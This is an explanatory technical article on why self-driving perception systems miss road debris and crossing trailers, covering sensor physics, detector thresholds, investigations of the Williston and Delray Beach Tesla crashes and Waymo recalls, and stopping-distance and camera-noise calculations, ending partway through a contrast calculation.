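# Sensor noise and misleading road objects in self-driving perception

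## How a self-driving car senses the road and why it misses things

A self-driving car steers and brakes based on its perception system, which consists of sensors and the software that turns their measurements into a description of the car's surroundings. That description is least reliable for things that do not belong on a road, such as lost cargo, shed tyres and parts of other vehicles. Human drivers have trouble with them too. Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and about 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025).

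Suppose a silver door panel lies in a motorway lane and a silver car is driving further ahead in the same lane. In the camera image of a car approaching from behind, the panel and the silver car overlap. Whether the approaching car brakes depends on a chain of steps, which *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) groups into sensing, perception, planning and control. The sensors take readings many times a second. Detection picks out the objects in each set of readings. Tracking links the detections over time, which gives each object a history and a speed, and prediction extends that history a few seconds into the future. Planning then chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted positions, and the control system operates the steering and brakes.

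An error early in this chain affects every later step. If the detector draws a single box around the panel and the car ahead, the tracker receives one vehicle moving at the speed of traffic. The prediction step then has that vehicle driving on, the planner does not slow down, and the self-driving car hits the panel even though every step after detection worked as designed. Detectors are known to merge objects in this way. Even methods built to find unknown objects tend to outline them incompletely where they resemble a known category, as Zheng (2025) notes in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*.

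Later steps can also correct an earlier error. The system in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the cones and barriers it has detected and counts the detections of each. If the camera network stops detecting one for a few frames, for example because something blocks the view, the tracker can keep it on the list as long as the laser sensor still detects it and its count is high enough.

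Not every car separates these steps so clearly. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's software as an end-to-end network that turns camera images into driving commands, while the robotaxi company Waymo keeps separate networks for perception and planning so that its engineers can tell a misreading of the scene from a bad decision. In an end-to-end system, a missed object may show up only as a failure to slow down. Both kinds of system still have to detect what is on the road, and that work is unfinished. The notes for version 15 of Tesla's software, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), still list better detection of road debris and small animals among the improvements.

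### What the sensors measure

A camera is a passive sensor, so it depends on light from the sun, street lamps or the car's own headlights. It records the brightness and colour of the light reaching each pixel, but it does not measure distance. Software has to estimate distance, either from two cameras with slightly different views or from how objects shift between frames. In the scene above, the camera records one patch of silver pixels touching another.

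Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Each returning pulse gives a point in three-dimensional space and an intensity, which depends on how much light the surface reflected. The panel and the car ahead match in colour but are at different distances, so lidar can separate them cleanly if enough pulses hit the panel and return. Small objects may return too few. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded objects such as a bucket and a computer monitor on roads with a 128-beam lidar, which has twice as many beams as the sensor used for the standard dataset they trained on. Typical objects were less than a metre high and still produced fewer than 50 points on average. The researchers' benchmark leaves out objects with five points or fewer and objects more than 50 metres away, which is not far at motorway speed.

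Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and direction of whatever reflects them, as well as how fast it is approaching or receding. It works without daylight and copes well with fog, but it usually has poor angular resolution, which means it struggles to separate objects that lie close together in direction. Pandharipande and colleagues note that in nuScenes, one of the first large driving datasets to include radar, a whole vehicle often yields fewer than ten radar points. They say newer high-resolution radars should help to detect low-lying objects such as kerbs, manholes and road debris. Danny Atsmon, chief executive of the simulation company Cognata, says in MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* that "radar senses mainly metal". That is a simplification, since people reflect radio waves too, but radar may miss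 objects made of rubber, wood or plastic.

### What a detector puts out

A neural network trained on many human-labelled examples has to identify the objects in these readings. Detectors usually output a list of boxes, each with a category such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. A segmentation network instead assigns a category to every image pixel or lidar point.

A classification network typically ends in a step called softmax, which converts the network's internal values into class probabilities, as Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes*. These probabilities add up to one across the categories on the network's list. If the list has no entry for loose bodywork, all of the probability goes to the categories it does have. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that such networks therefore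 cannot output "none of the known categories", and that they tend to be overconfident about objects they were not trained on. A score of 0.9 for "car" means that "car" fits much better than the other categories on the list, but it is weak evidence that the object is a car.

Software then discards boxes that score below a threshold. The roadwork system requires a score of at least 0.75 for a barrier and 0.7 for a cone. Each threshold is a compromise between misses, where the detector fails to report a real obstacle, and false alarms, where it reports an obstacle that isn't there. For a given detector, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses. The standard method in radar is to fix the false-alarm rate in advance and then detect as much as that rate allows.

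Lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but causes more unnecessary stops, which can injure people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, drawing on a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation, reports that sudden braking, often for debris that did not exist, was the most common cause of injury among people testing autonomous vehicles. An obstacle detected too late for the car to brake is also effectively a miss. Distant pedestrians and motorcycles occupy very few pixels, and *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that a detector that overlooks them may leave the vehicle too little time to react.

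### Who is responsible for watching the road

The consequences of a miss depend on whether a person is supposed to catch it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sorts vehicles into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the car may steer, accelerate and brake, but NHTSA tells the human, "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the system drives and the human must take over on request. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area, and at Level 5, everywhere.

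A product's name does not always make clear whether the car needs a driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, and *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that it still requires a driver to monitor the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, which approved the system in April 2026, also requires this and holds the driver responsible, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026). Driverless cars also operate, but on a smaller scale. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles with only riders on board, and Tesla said in September 2026 that its robotaxis had driven one million miles unsupervised, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

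If a supervised car fails to detect the silver panel, the driver may still steer around it. This depends on the driver's attention and eyesight, and dim light or matching colours can hide the panel from both the camera and the person. A driverless car has no such backup, so its perception system has to describe the road well enough by itself.

### Three causes of a miss

Noise and clutter can both hide an object in the sensor data. Noise is random variation in a sensor's reading that does not come from the scene, such as the grain in a photograph taken at dusk. Clutter is real variation in the scene that can hide an object or be mistaken for one. Examples include patched asphalt and falling snow, whose flakes fill a lidar reading with points. Engineers often call both "noise", but they need different remedies. Averaging several readings reduces noise, but it does not remove the asphalt's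 texture, which is the same in every frame.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the strength of a measured signal divided by the typical size of its random variation. An object with a high SNR can still fail to stand out if its signal is too similar to that of the background. The contrast-to-noise ratio measures the difference between the two signals relative to the noise.

The first cause of a miss is a weak signal, where the object barely changes the sensor's reading or changes it no more than noise and clutter do. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that low light adds noise and weakens the image features that detectors depend on. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has named low-light detection as one of the main obstacles to longer night hours for the company's robotaxis. *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*, a report by the Turkish technology site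 DonanımHaber, gives the example of a small grey animal on grey ground. Lidar has trouble with gravel and ruts because they are so low that their points blend into the natural undulations of the road surface, a problem that *LOGOS* (2026) tries to solve.

A self-driving system can miss an unfamiliar object even when the sensor signal is strong. An object unlike those in the system's training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD), though researchers define the term differently. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, reserve it for categories wholly absent from training and call a rare example of a known category, such as an odd type of vehicle, an anomaly. Chan and colleagues use "anomaly" for the unknown categories themselves and exclude a car in a new colour, which would not be OOD under the first definition either.

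How a network handles an OOD object depends on the network's design. A segmentation network must label every pixel, so it mislabels the object, often with high confidence. A box detector can miss the object entirely. *UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024) found that standard detectors tend to ignore unknown objects. This is unsurprising, since training usually treats everything without a label as background.

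The third cause is a misleading appearance, in which a clear sensor reading leads to the wrong conclusion. A look-alike resembles something else by accident, while an adversarial object is designed to make a perception system err. Researchers at UC Irvine, for instance, describe an attack with an object that looks like a harmless obstacle in the road but that self-driving software fails to detect, so the car drives into it.

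### Five hard cases

A strip of black tyre tread is hard to detect at night mainly because its signal is weak. It reflects little of the headlights' beam back to the camera, and the asphalt around it is nearly as dark. Lidar emits its own light but also needs some of it to return. Guidehouse Insights reports that the lidar maker Ouster once aimed a sensor at a car in a coating that absorbs more than 99.965 per cent of visible light, and that Ouster's spokesman estimated the sensor would stop detecting the car beyond about 20 metres. Tyre rubber is not nearly as dark as that coating, but it also weakens the lidar's return. Torn tread also takes irregular shapes that may be rare in training data, and from a distance it can look like a tar repair.

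The 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, involved a white trailer against a bright sky, which is a weak-signal case in full daylight. Light is plentiful and the SNR is high, but the trailer has little contrast with the sky. A detector trained mostly on rear views of trucks may also fail to recognize the long side of a trailer, and in data from a radar that measures height poorly, the trailer can resemble an overhead road sign.

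The sensors may easily detect an overturned boat, which is large and well lit, but boats are not among the 19 categories of Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset on which most segmentation networks train. Miller argues that lidar and radar have the advantage here because they detect physical objects regardless of how often the system has encountered them before. This is true of the raw measurements, but not necessarily of the software that interprets them. When Nekrasov and colleagues tested networks on lidar data alone, the networks still tended to label unknown objects as familiar ones with high confidence. The software could also mistake the boat for a van if its smooth white hull looks enough like a van's side.

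A picture of a cyclist on the back of a van is a look-alike. It first causes a false alarm, because the software detects a cyclist who is not there. The software can then miss the van if it places that cyclist at the wrong distance. A stop sign deliberately altered with stickers is an adversarial object. Dirt or fading can cause the same wrong output by weakening the signal, and the sensor data do not show whether anyone intended it, so the line between adversarial objects and ordinary wear is less clear than the definition suggests.

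The silver panel belongs under all three headings because it contrasts poorly with the car ahead, ordinary training data has no "detached door" category, and its paint and curvature are those of a car. A brighter headlight would not fix the last two problems, and a thousand labelled photographs of loose panels would do little about the low contrast.

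## Finding which stage failed after a collision

Brighter headlights prevent some misses and better training data prevents others, so after a collision an investigator has to find out which stage failed, from the sensors to the brakes. The common explanation that the camera could not see the object fully explains a collision only if the car would have avoided it with a perfect image. For several well-known collisions, that is doubtful or clearly false.

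### Five questions, from sensor to driver

An investigator can follow the chain in order and ask five questions, each of which needs different evidence.

1. Did a sensor record a usable signal from the object? The best evidence is the car's own data from the seconds before impact: camera frames, lidar points and raw radar returns. Video from a phone or a separate dashcam is weaker evidence, because that camera has its own lens, exposure and position.
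2. Did the software detect an object? A log may list detections and tracks with their times. An object that the detector picks up in one frame and loses in the next may never become a stable track, so investigators need the whole sequence.
3. Did the software rate the object as harmful? Cars drive over leaves and under road signs all day, and nobody could use a car that braked for all of them. The evidence here is the category assigned to the object, any score for expected damage, and a record of the detections that a filter discarded.
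4. Did the planner respond, and strongly enough? Brake commands, steering angle and the planned path answer this.
5. Did the car warn the driver in time? Investigators compare the time of each alert with the moment the object came into view. The question does not arise for a driverless car.

The earliest "no" marks where the failure began, but a later stage might have failed as well. Engineers can check by replaying the recorded data with the error corrected, for example by inserting the missing detection, and seeing whether the simulated car brakes. Driving the same road again is a poor substitute. Dnistran (2025) reports in *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* that Guy Mangiamele of AMCI Testing, which tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) over more than 1,000 miles, found that it could handle a situation many times and then "inexplicably fail the next time".

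If the log contains no detection, the sensor may have recorded nothing, the detector may have missed a clear signal, or a filter may have discarded a correct detection before it reached the log. With an end-to-end network, investigators may have only the input images and the output driving commands.

### Williston, 2016: a white trailer and a bright sky

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S. The car was running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and drove under the side of the trailer at 74 mph. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver.

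Tesla said, in a statement reprinted by Traffic Technology Today, that neither the driver nor Autopilot noticed the trailer's white side because the sky behind it was so bright. This explanation places the failure at the camera, and it is plausible. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a clear afternoon with the sun high and behind the car. Sunlight from that direction falls on the side of the trailer facing the car and could make it about as bright as the sky. It would not shine into the camera, though, and a witness told investigators that glare was not a problem.

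The car also had radar, which a bright sky does not affect. According to Good Morning America, Musk wrote on Twitter that the radar tunes out objects such as overhead road signs to avoid "false braking events". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) explains that when a sign stands on a rise, or the road dips under a bridge, the radar reading often looks like a collision course. Map data and GPS do not give height accurately enough to tell whether the car will pass underneath, and by the time the slope changes it is too late to brake. A high trailer across the road could produce a similar reading.

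Tesla gave US Senate staff two theories of the crash, according to an unnamed source in *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016). Either the camera and the radar both failed to detect the truck, or the camera missed it and the computer dismissed the radar signal as a false one, possibly from an overpass or sign. Under the second theory, the radar worked but the software rejected a correct reading.

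Investigators could not tell from the car's log which of these theories was right. Tesla gave the NTSB 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash. The cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, so the sensors had been working, but it detected none in the final 1 minute 35 seconds. The log contained no sign that the system had identified the truck. The camera images investigators recovered came from an unrelated earlier event. Without crash images or raw radar returns, a log like this would probably look the same whichever theory was right. The NTSB attributed a steady fall in motor demand over the last 9.7 seconds to the downhill road, though it could be mistaken for an attempt to slow down. The board had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the data because no commercially available tool could read them.

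The evidence about the car's design is much firmer. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains that automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's processing chip classified targets using a large dataset of the rear ends of vehicles, so the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. Tesla had designed the radar part of the system for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. On a test track, neither a Model S nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively when a realistic artificial vehicle crossed its path. None of the manufacturers and suppliers that NHTSA surveyed had designed automatic braking in cars up to model year 2016 to handle crossing traffic.

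An earlier research project sponsored by NHTSA had found two reasons for this limit: braking systems usually recognised a crossing target very late or not at all, and braking for such targets might cause more false activations. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". NHTSA found no defect, but added that closing its investigation was not a finding that no defect existed.

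If the trailer had been dark red, it would have stood out against the sky, but the car would probably still have hit it. The camera software was designed to detect the backs of vehicles, and the radar software to detect traffic going the same way. However, according to the NTSB report, when cruise control was on, the car could also brake for an object it could not classify as a vehicle if both the camera and the radar detected it. Better contrast might have let the camera detect the trailer, though the radar would have had to detect it too.

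The driver had time to react. NHTSA's reconstruction indicates that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, and the NTSB calculated that the sight distance allowed up to 10.4 seconds. The collision warning never sounded. Autopilot's other alerts were triggered when the driver's hands were off the wheel, and the system had detected them on the wheel for only 25 seconds during 37 minutes of use. Tesla later changed the timing so that, above 45 mph with no vehicle ahead, the first of these alerts came after two minutes. A car at 74 mph travels about four kilometres in that time. Such an alert may keep a driver more attentive, but it cannot warn of a particular truck.

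Tesla's other remedy, announced in *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), was to let radar act as a primary sensor without confirmation from the camera. To avoid braking for every sign, Tesla's cars would record where stationary radar objects stood and compare when the software would have braked with what drivers did. Objects that several cars had passed safely would go on a list of harmless ones, as CleanTechnica describes. This remedy works better for a rejected radar signal than for a badly exposed picture. Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, a change that NHTSA has examined in its investigation of Tesla crashes in reduced visibility.

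### Delray Beach, 2019: the same crash before dawn

Almost three years later, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove at 69 mph under the side of a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died. The lighting was nearly the opposite of Williston's, since the crash happened at 6.17 a.m., about half an hour before sunrise, and there were no street lights near the junction.

For this crash, Tesla supplied about six seconds of video from the forward camera, and NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) reproduces stills from it. The truck, which was crossing at about 11 mph, is visible. The camera therefore recorded enough for a person to see the truck, but that does not prove the image was clear enough for the software.

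Tesla's account places the failure at detection and tracking. The company told investigators that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck", and that no camera detection ever matched a radar detection. The word "consistently" suggests that the software detected the truck in some frames and lost it in others. Tesla added that it had not designed the warning and braking systems to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. The car might therefore not have braked even if the system had detected the truck more consistently.

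The Williston crash happened on a clear afternoon and the other before dawn, so neither a bright sky nor darkness can explain both. In each crash, a trailer was moving across the road, and the car's braking system was designed for rear-end collisions and required two sensors to agree. Two crashes are a small sample, and the cars differed in age and equipment, but the comparison makes poor contrast less convincing as the main cause at Williston.

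The hands-off alert was again too slow. The driver switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before impact. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but at 69 mph the first alert would have come only after about 25 seconds. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

Both crashes also happened on roads outside the system's operating limits. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to limited-access highways, but the software let the driver turn it on at Delray Beach, where the road had 34 side roads and driveways along a five-mile stretch. After Williston, the NTSB had urged manufacturers to block such use. Tesla argued that these limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them. Blocking Autopilot on roads with cross traffic would have required no improvement in perception, and it would have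 left both drivers in charge of steering and speed. This might not have saved them, but it would have made it much harder for them to stop watching the road.

### The metal ramp, 2025

In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out to cross the United States in a Model Y using FSD (Supervised). About 60 miles into the trip, the car was traveling at roughly 75 mph when it hit a metal ramp lying on the highway. Dnistran reports that the car did not brake or swerve, and that the impact damaged its suspension.

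CarScoops reports eight seconds of clear warning at 76 mph, which is about 270 metres of road. That was more than enough time to change lanes. According to Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025), the passenger spotted the object well in advance, but the driver did not put his hands on the wheel until the last second.

The two men's video shows the ramp clearly, so the car's cameras probably recorded it too. The published accounts include no frames from those cameras and no log data, so they do not show which stage failed. The software may have failed to detect the ramp, or it may have detected something and rated it as harmless. According to Landymore's *Tesla Fans Try Coast-to-Coast Self-Driving Trip, Crash Almost Immediately*, the passenger at first made the second kind of mistake, remarking that it "looks like roadkill".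 If the software did the same, a sharper camera would have helped only by revealing the ramp's shape sooner. The system may also have recognised a solid obstacle and then failed in planning. The accounts do not establish whether the car gave any alert.

Landymore suggests that sensors "that don't get blinded by sunlight" might have prevented the crash. Lidar or radar might well have helped, but nothing published shows that sunlight blinded the cameras.

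In August 2026, a Tesla owner posted dashcam footage of a car driving over a log at 32 mph without braking. The car was running FSD v14.1 Lite, a version for Tesla's older computers. Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* describes the road as wet and foggy, so a weak signal is more plausible here than it was with the ramp. But the footage cannot show what the software detected, which is the same gap as in the ramp case.

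Occlusion, where something blocks the view, is another possibility to rule out. Fred Lambert, who wrote Electrek's report on the ramp, recalls driving over a burst truck tyre on Autopilot in 2020 while following a truck that had just run over it. He had less than two seconds to react and does not know whether the car detected the tyre. The truck may have hidden it from the cameras until the truck had passed over it.

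### Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

US carmakers must describe safety defects to NHTSA in a recall filing. Waymo's filings are short and don't include the underlying logs, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account. But the filings often reveal more about which stage failed than any video of the ramp.

#### The utility pole

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only under four conditions at once:

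- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map had no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface.
- The perception system had assigned the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- There was no other object near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo does not define "damage score" in the filing, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs such an estimate to drive through a floating plastic bag without an emergency stop. To score the pole, the software must first have detected something there, so the failure was in the harm rating and not in the camera's ability to see the pole.

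The last condition also means that a car might previously have steered clear of a pole only because a rubbish bin stood beside it. Uneventful trips past poles were therefore weak evidence that the damage scores were right.

Waymo updated the software on all 672 affected cars to improve their response to poles and added the missing road edges to its map. The map change can help a car keep away from a pole even if the damage score is still too low.

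#### Chains and gates

A year later, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 cars because of collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven of these, and Waymo later reported nine more. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records no injuries. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection".

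That wording could cover a thin chain that produced an unreliable detection, a gate that the software rated as passable, or a planner that reacted too weakly. The sixteen collisions involved different barriers and may not share a cause. Waymo completed the software update in December 2024 and says it significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. This suggests the update worked to some extent, but it does not identify which stage had failed.

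#### The flooded lane

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away.

The sensors had recorded a signal, the software had detected the hazard, and the car had slowed down, but it did not stop. The word "potentially" leaves some doubt about why. The software may have rated the danger from the water as too uncertain to justify stopping, or the planner may have continued too readily on a faster road. Waymo left the cause field in the filing blank.

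The recall covered 3,791 cars. Waymo's first remedy was to keep them off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high, which reduces the danger without repairing either possible fault. A full remedy was still under development in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

#### Closed freeway lanes

Several stages can need repair at once. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In one set of incidents, they passed between the cones that closed a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the incidents to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Waymo's June update improved recognition of these zones, gave them higher priority and made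 cars slow down when they might be in one.

The update apparently did not end the problem. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports that California's motor vehicle department had already banned the company from the state's freeways by then.

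### The cases compared

| Case | Stage that failed | Strength of evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | No recorded detection; either a missed signal or a rejected radar reading | Strong on the design limits, weak on what the sensors recorded, because no crash images exist | Tesla gave radar a larger role and changed the timing of hands-off alerts |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Unsteady detection and tracking, with no match between camera and radar | Fairly strong: camera video and Tesla's statement to the NTSB | The NTSB again pressed for limits on where Autopilot works; Tesla disputed that such limits apply |
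| Metal ramp, 2025 | Unknown; the car did not brake or swerve | Weak: video from inside the car, but no public logs | No public remedy specific to this crash |
| Utility pole, 2024 | Harm rating (low damage score), with no road edge on the map as a backup | Strong on the stage, though it rests on Waymo's account | New software and added road edges |
| Chains and gates, recalled 2025 | Detection or response | Moderate: 16 known collisions, but Waymo does not separate the causes | New software |
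| Flooded lane, 2026 | Response: the car slowed but did not stop | Strong that the car detected water, weak on why it continued | Restrictions on where and when cars drive; full remedy unfinished in May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones, 2026 | Recognition, priorities or both | Moderate: Waymo names both possibilities | New software in June, then another recall in November |

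## Calculating whether an object can be seen in time

Investigators of the Williston crash never learned what the camera had recorded, because no images survived, but engineers designing a car can estimate what its camera will record of a given object. They use the car's speed and brakes to calculate how far away it must detect the object, then use the camera's optics and noise to calculate whether the object will stand out at that distance.

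### The distance the car needs

A car that brakes for an obstacle first travels some way at full speed while the software detects the obstacle, confirms it over several frames and applies the brakes. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration, this part takes up v·t metres. Braking then lasts v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The required detection distance is

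d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car covers 15 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, or 90 metres in total. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², braking takes 112.5 metres and the total rises to about 128.

| Speed | Dry road, 6 m/s² | Wet road, 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 43 m | 60 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 90 m | 128 m |
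| 36 m/s (130 km/h) | 127 m | 181 m |

Regulation 157, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rules for automated lane-keeping systems, uses the same arithmetic. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to impact is more than v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v is the difference in speed. Multiplying that by v gives the formula above with a slightly shorter reaction time. The system must also stop for a blocked lane at any speed up to its maximum, which the manufacturer must base on how far ahead the system can detect. The upper limit is 130 km/h, which took effect in January 2023 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

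A detection range means little unless the object is specified. The regulation suggests, as one self-check, that the system should have detected something at or beyond its declared range since the car started. Detecting a truck would satisfy that check without proving that the system can detect a strip of rubber at the same distance.

The formula can also give the highest speed at which a car can stop within a given detection range. A range of 50 metres, the cut-off in the lidar benchmark by Nekrasov and colleagues, supports about 78 km/h on a dry road. *A Strategy for Assessing Safe Use of Sensors in Autonomous Road Vehicles* points out that an automated car can make up for weaker sensing by slowing down. The Model Y that hit the metal ramp at about 76 mph would have needed roughly 113 metres to stop. If the ramp was in clear view from 270 metres, as CarScoops reported, the software had more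 than four seconds to detect it before braking became urgent.

Steering around an object does not always take less room than stopping. Under Regulation 157, lane changes should stay below about 1 m/s² of extra sideways acceleration. At that rate, moving 3.5 metres sideways takes at least 3.7 seconds, or 112 metres at 30 m/s, not counting reaction time. A hard swerve at 4 m/s² halves the distance to 56 metres, but it needs an empty lane and good grip.

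### How many pixels the object covers

An object of height h at distance d spans an angle of about h/d radians. An object 15 cm high at 100 metres therefore spans about 0.0015 radians, or 0.086 degrees. Suppose the camera has 3,840 by 2,160 pixels and the lens spreads them evenly across its field of view. A wide camera covering 120 degrees has 32 pixels per degree, so the object is 2.75 pixels high. A telephoto camera covering 30 degrees has 128 pixels per degree, so the object is 11 pixels high.

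If the object is 60 cm wide, like a piece of tyre tread, it covers about 30 pixels in the wide image and 480 in the telephoto image. Pixel area falls with the square of distance, so at the 128 metres needed on the wet road, the object covers only about 18 pixels in the wide image. Even these figures overstate how many pixels show only the object, because an object 2.75 pixels high completely fills just one or two rows, and the pixels at its edges mix its light with light from the road.

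Identifying an object takes more pixels than detecting it. Koren (2026), in *Image quality testing based on information metrics*, suggests judging identification by features about a tenth of the object's size, but notes that this rule needs more research. A tenth of the tread's height is about one pixel in the telephoto image and about a quarter of a pixel in the wide one. The wide camera might therefore show that something is in the lane but not whether it is rubber or steel, which the software has to know to estimate the harm of driving over it.

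### How a pixel turns light into a noisy number

EMVA Standard 1288 (European Machine Vision Association, 2021) describes how a pixel converts light to a grey value. Photons hit the pixel during the exposure, and a fraction of them, called the quantum efficiency, produce electrons. The electronics convert the collected charge to a voltage, amplify it and round it to a whole number. By the standard's formula, a pixel 3 micrometres across receives about 2,500 photons in 10 milliseconds for every microwatt of green light per square centimetre of sensor. *Radiometry and Photometry for Autonomous Vehicles and Machines* (Jenkin and Zhao, 2021) estimates such counts for many lighting conditions to find the limits that no passive camera can exceed.

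Some of the noise comes from the light itself. Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons a pixel collects varies between exposures. If the average is N, the standard deviation is √N. This variation is called photon shot noise, and better electronics cannot remove it. A pixel that averages 10,000 electrons has shot noise of 100 electrons, or 1%, while a pixel that averages 100 electrons has shot noise of 10 electrons, or 10%.

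The sensor adds noise of its own. Reading out a pixel introduces an error of typical size r, the read noise, however bright the scene is. Heat also frees electrons in complete darkness. This dark current grows with exposure time and temperature, and if it contributes D electrons on average, the number varies by about √D. The camera can subtract the average but not the variation. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so

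SNR = N / √(N + r² + D)

With a read noise of 3 electrons and negligible dark current, the SNR is 100 at 10,000 electrons and 9.6 at 100 electrons. The formula leaves out the small rounding error.

A pixel can hold a limited number of electrons. Its SNR is highest just as it fills up, where shot noise dominates. Teledyne Vision Solutions' *EMVA 1288 Overview* gives peak figures above 40 decibels for the best cameras in its range. Forty decibels is an SNR of 100, which corresponds to about 10,000 electrons. Once a pixel is full, it can't record any more light, so two surfaces that both fill their pixels look identical. A white trailer could become indistinguishable from a bright sky if the exposure were too long.

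Dynamic range is the span from the darkest to the brightest light that a camera can record usefully. Many car cameras extend it by merging long and short exposures. However, Image Engineering's *Contrast Transfer Accuracy (CTA)* describes how the SNR can drop from acceptable to critical at brightness levels where exposures are combined. A debris detector could then do worse on a moderately bright road than on a darker one.

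Stray light inside the lens also limits what a camera can detect. Koren notes that some sensors reach a dynamic range of 150 decibels, but reflections from the lens surfaces and barrel keep the whole camera well below that. Coatings reduce the reflection at each glass surface from 4% to 0.4% at best. Stray light brightens an object and its background alike in the image, so it adds shot noise but no contrast. If it doubles the light in part of the image, a 2% difference between debris and road shrinks to 1%. Dried road salt on the lens reduces contrast in the same way.

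These calculations assume unprocessed data and a pixel whose output rises in proportion to the light. Jaehne warns in *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* that this simple model no longer fits a growing number of cameras. The formula still helps show which source of noise matters most, but engineers have to measure the result for a camera that merges exposures.

### From signal to contrast

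An SNR of 100 means that a pixel measures the brightness of the road to within about 1%. Whether debris stands out depends on how much its brightness differs from the road's. For an object covering n pixels, the contrast-to-noise ratio is

CNR = |N_object − N_background| × √n / √(N + r² + D)

The factor √n appears because adding up n pixels multiplies the difference by n but the random error only by √n. The formula assumes that the software knows the background's average brightness accurately, for example from a much larger area of road around the object.

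Suppose debris is 2% brighter than the asphalt and covers 30 pixels, like the tread in the wide camera. In good light, at 10,000 electrons per pixel, the difference is 200 electrons and the noise is 100, so the CNR is 2 for a single pixel and 11 for the whole object. At 100 electrons per pixel, the difference is 2 electrons and the noise is 10.4, so the CNR for the whole object is about 1.

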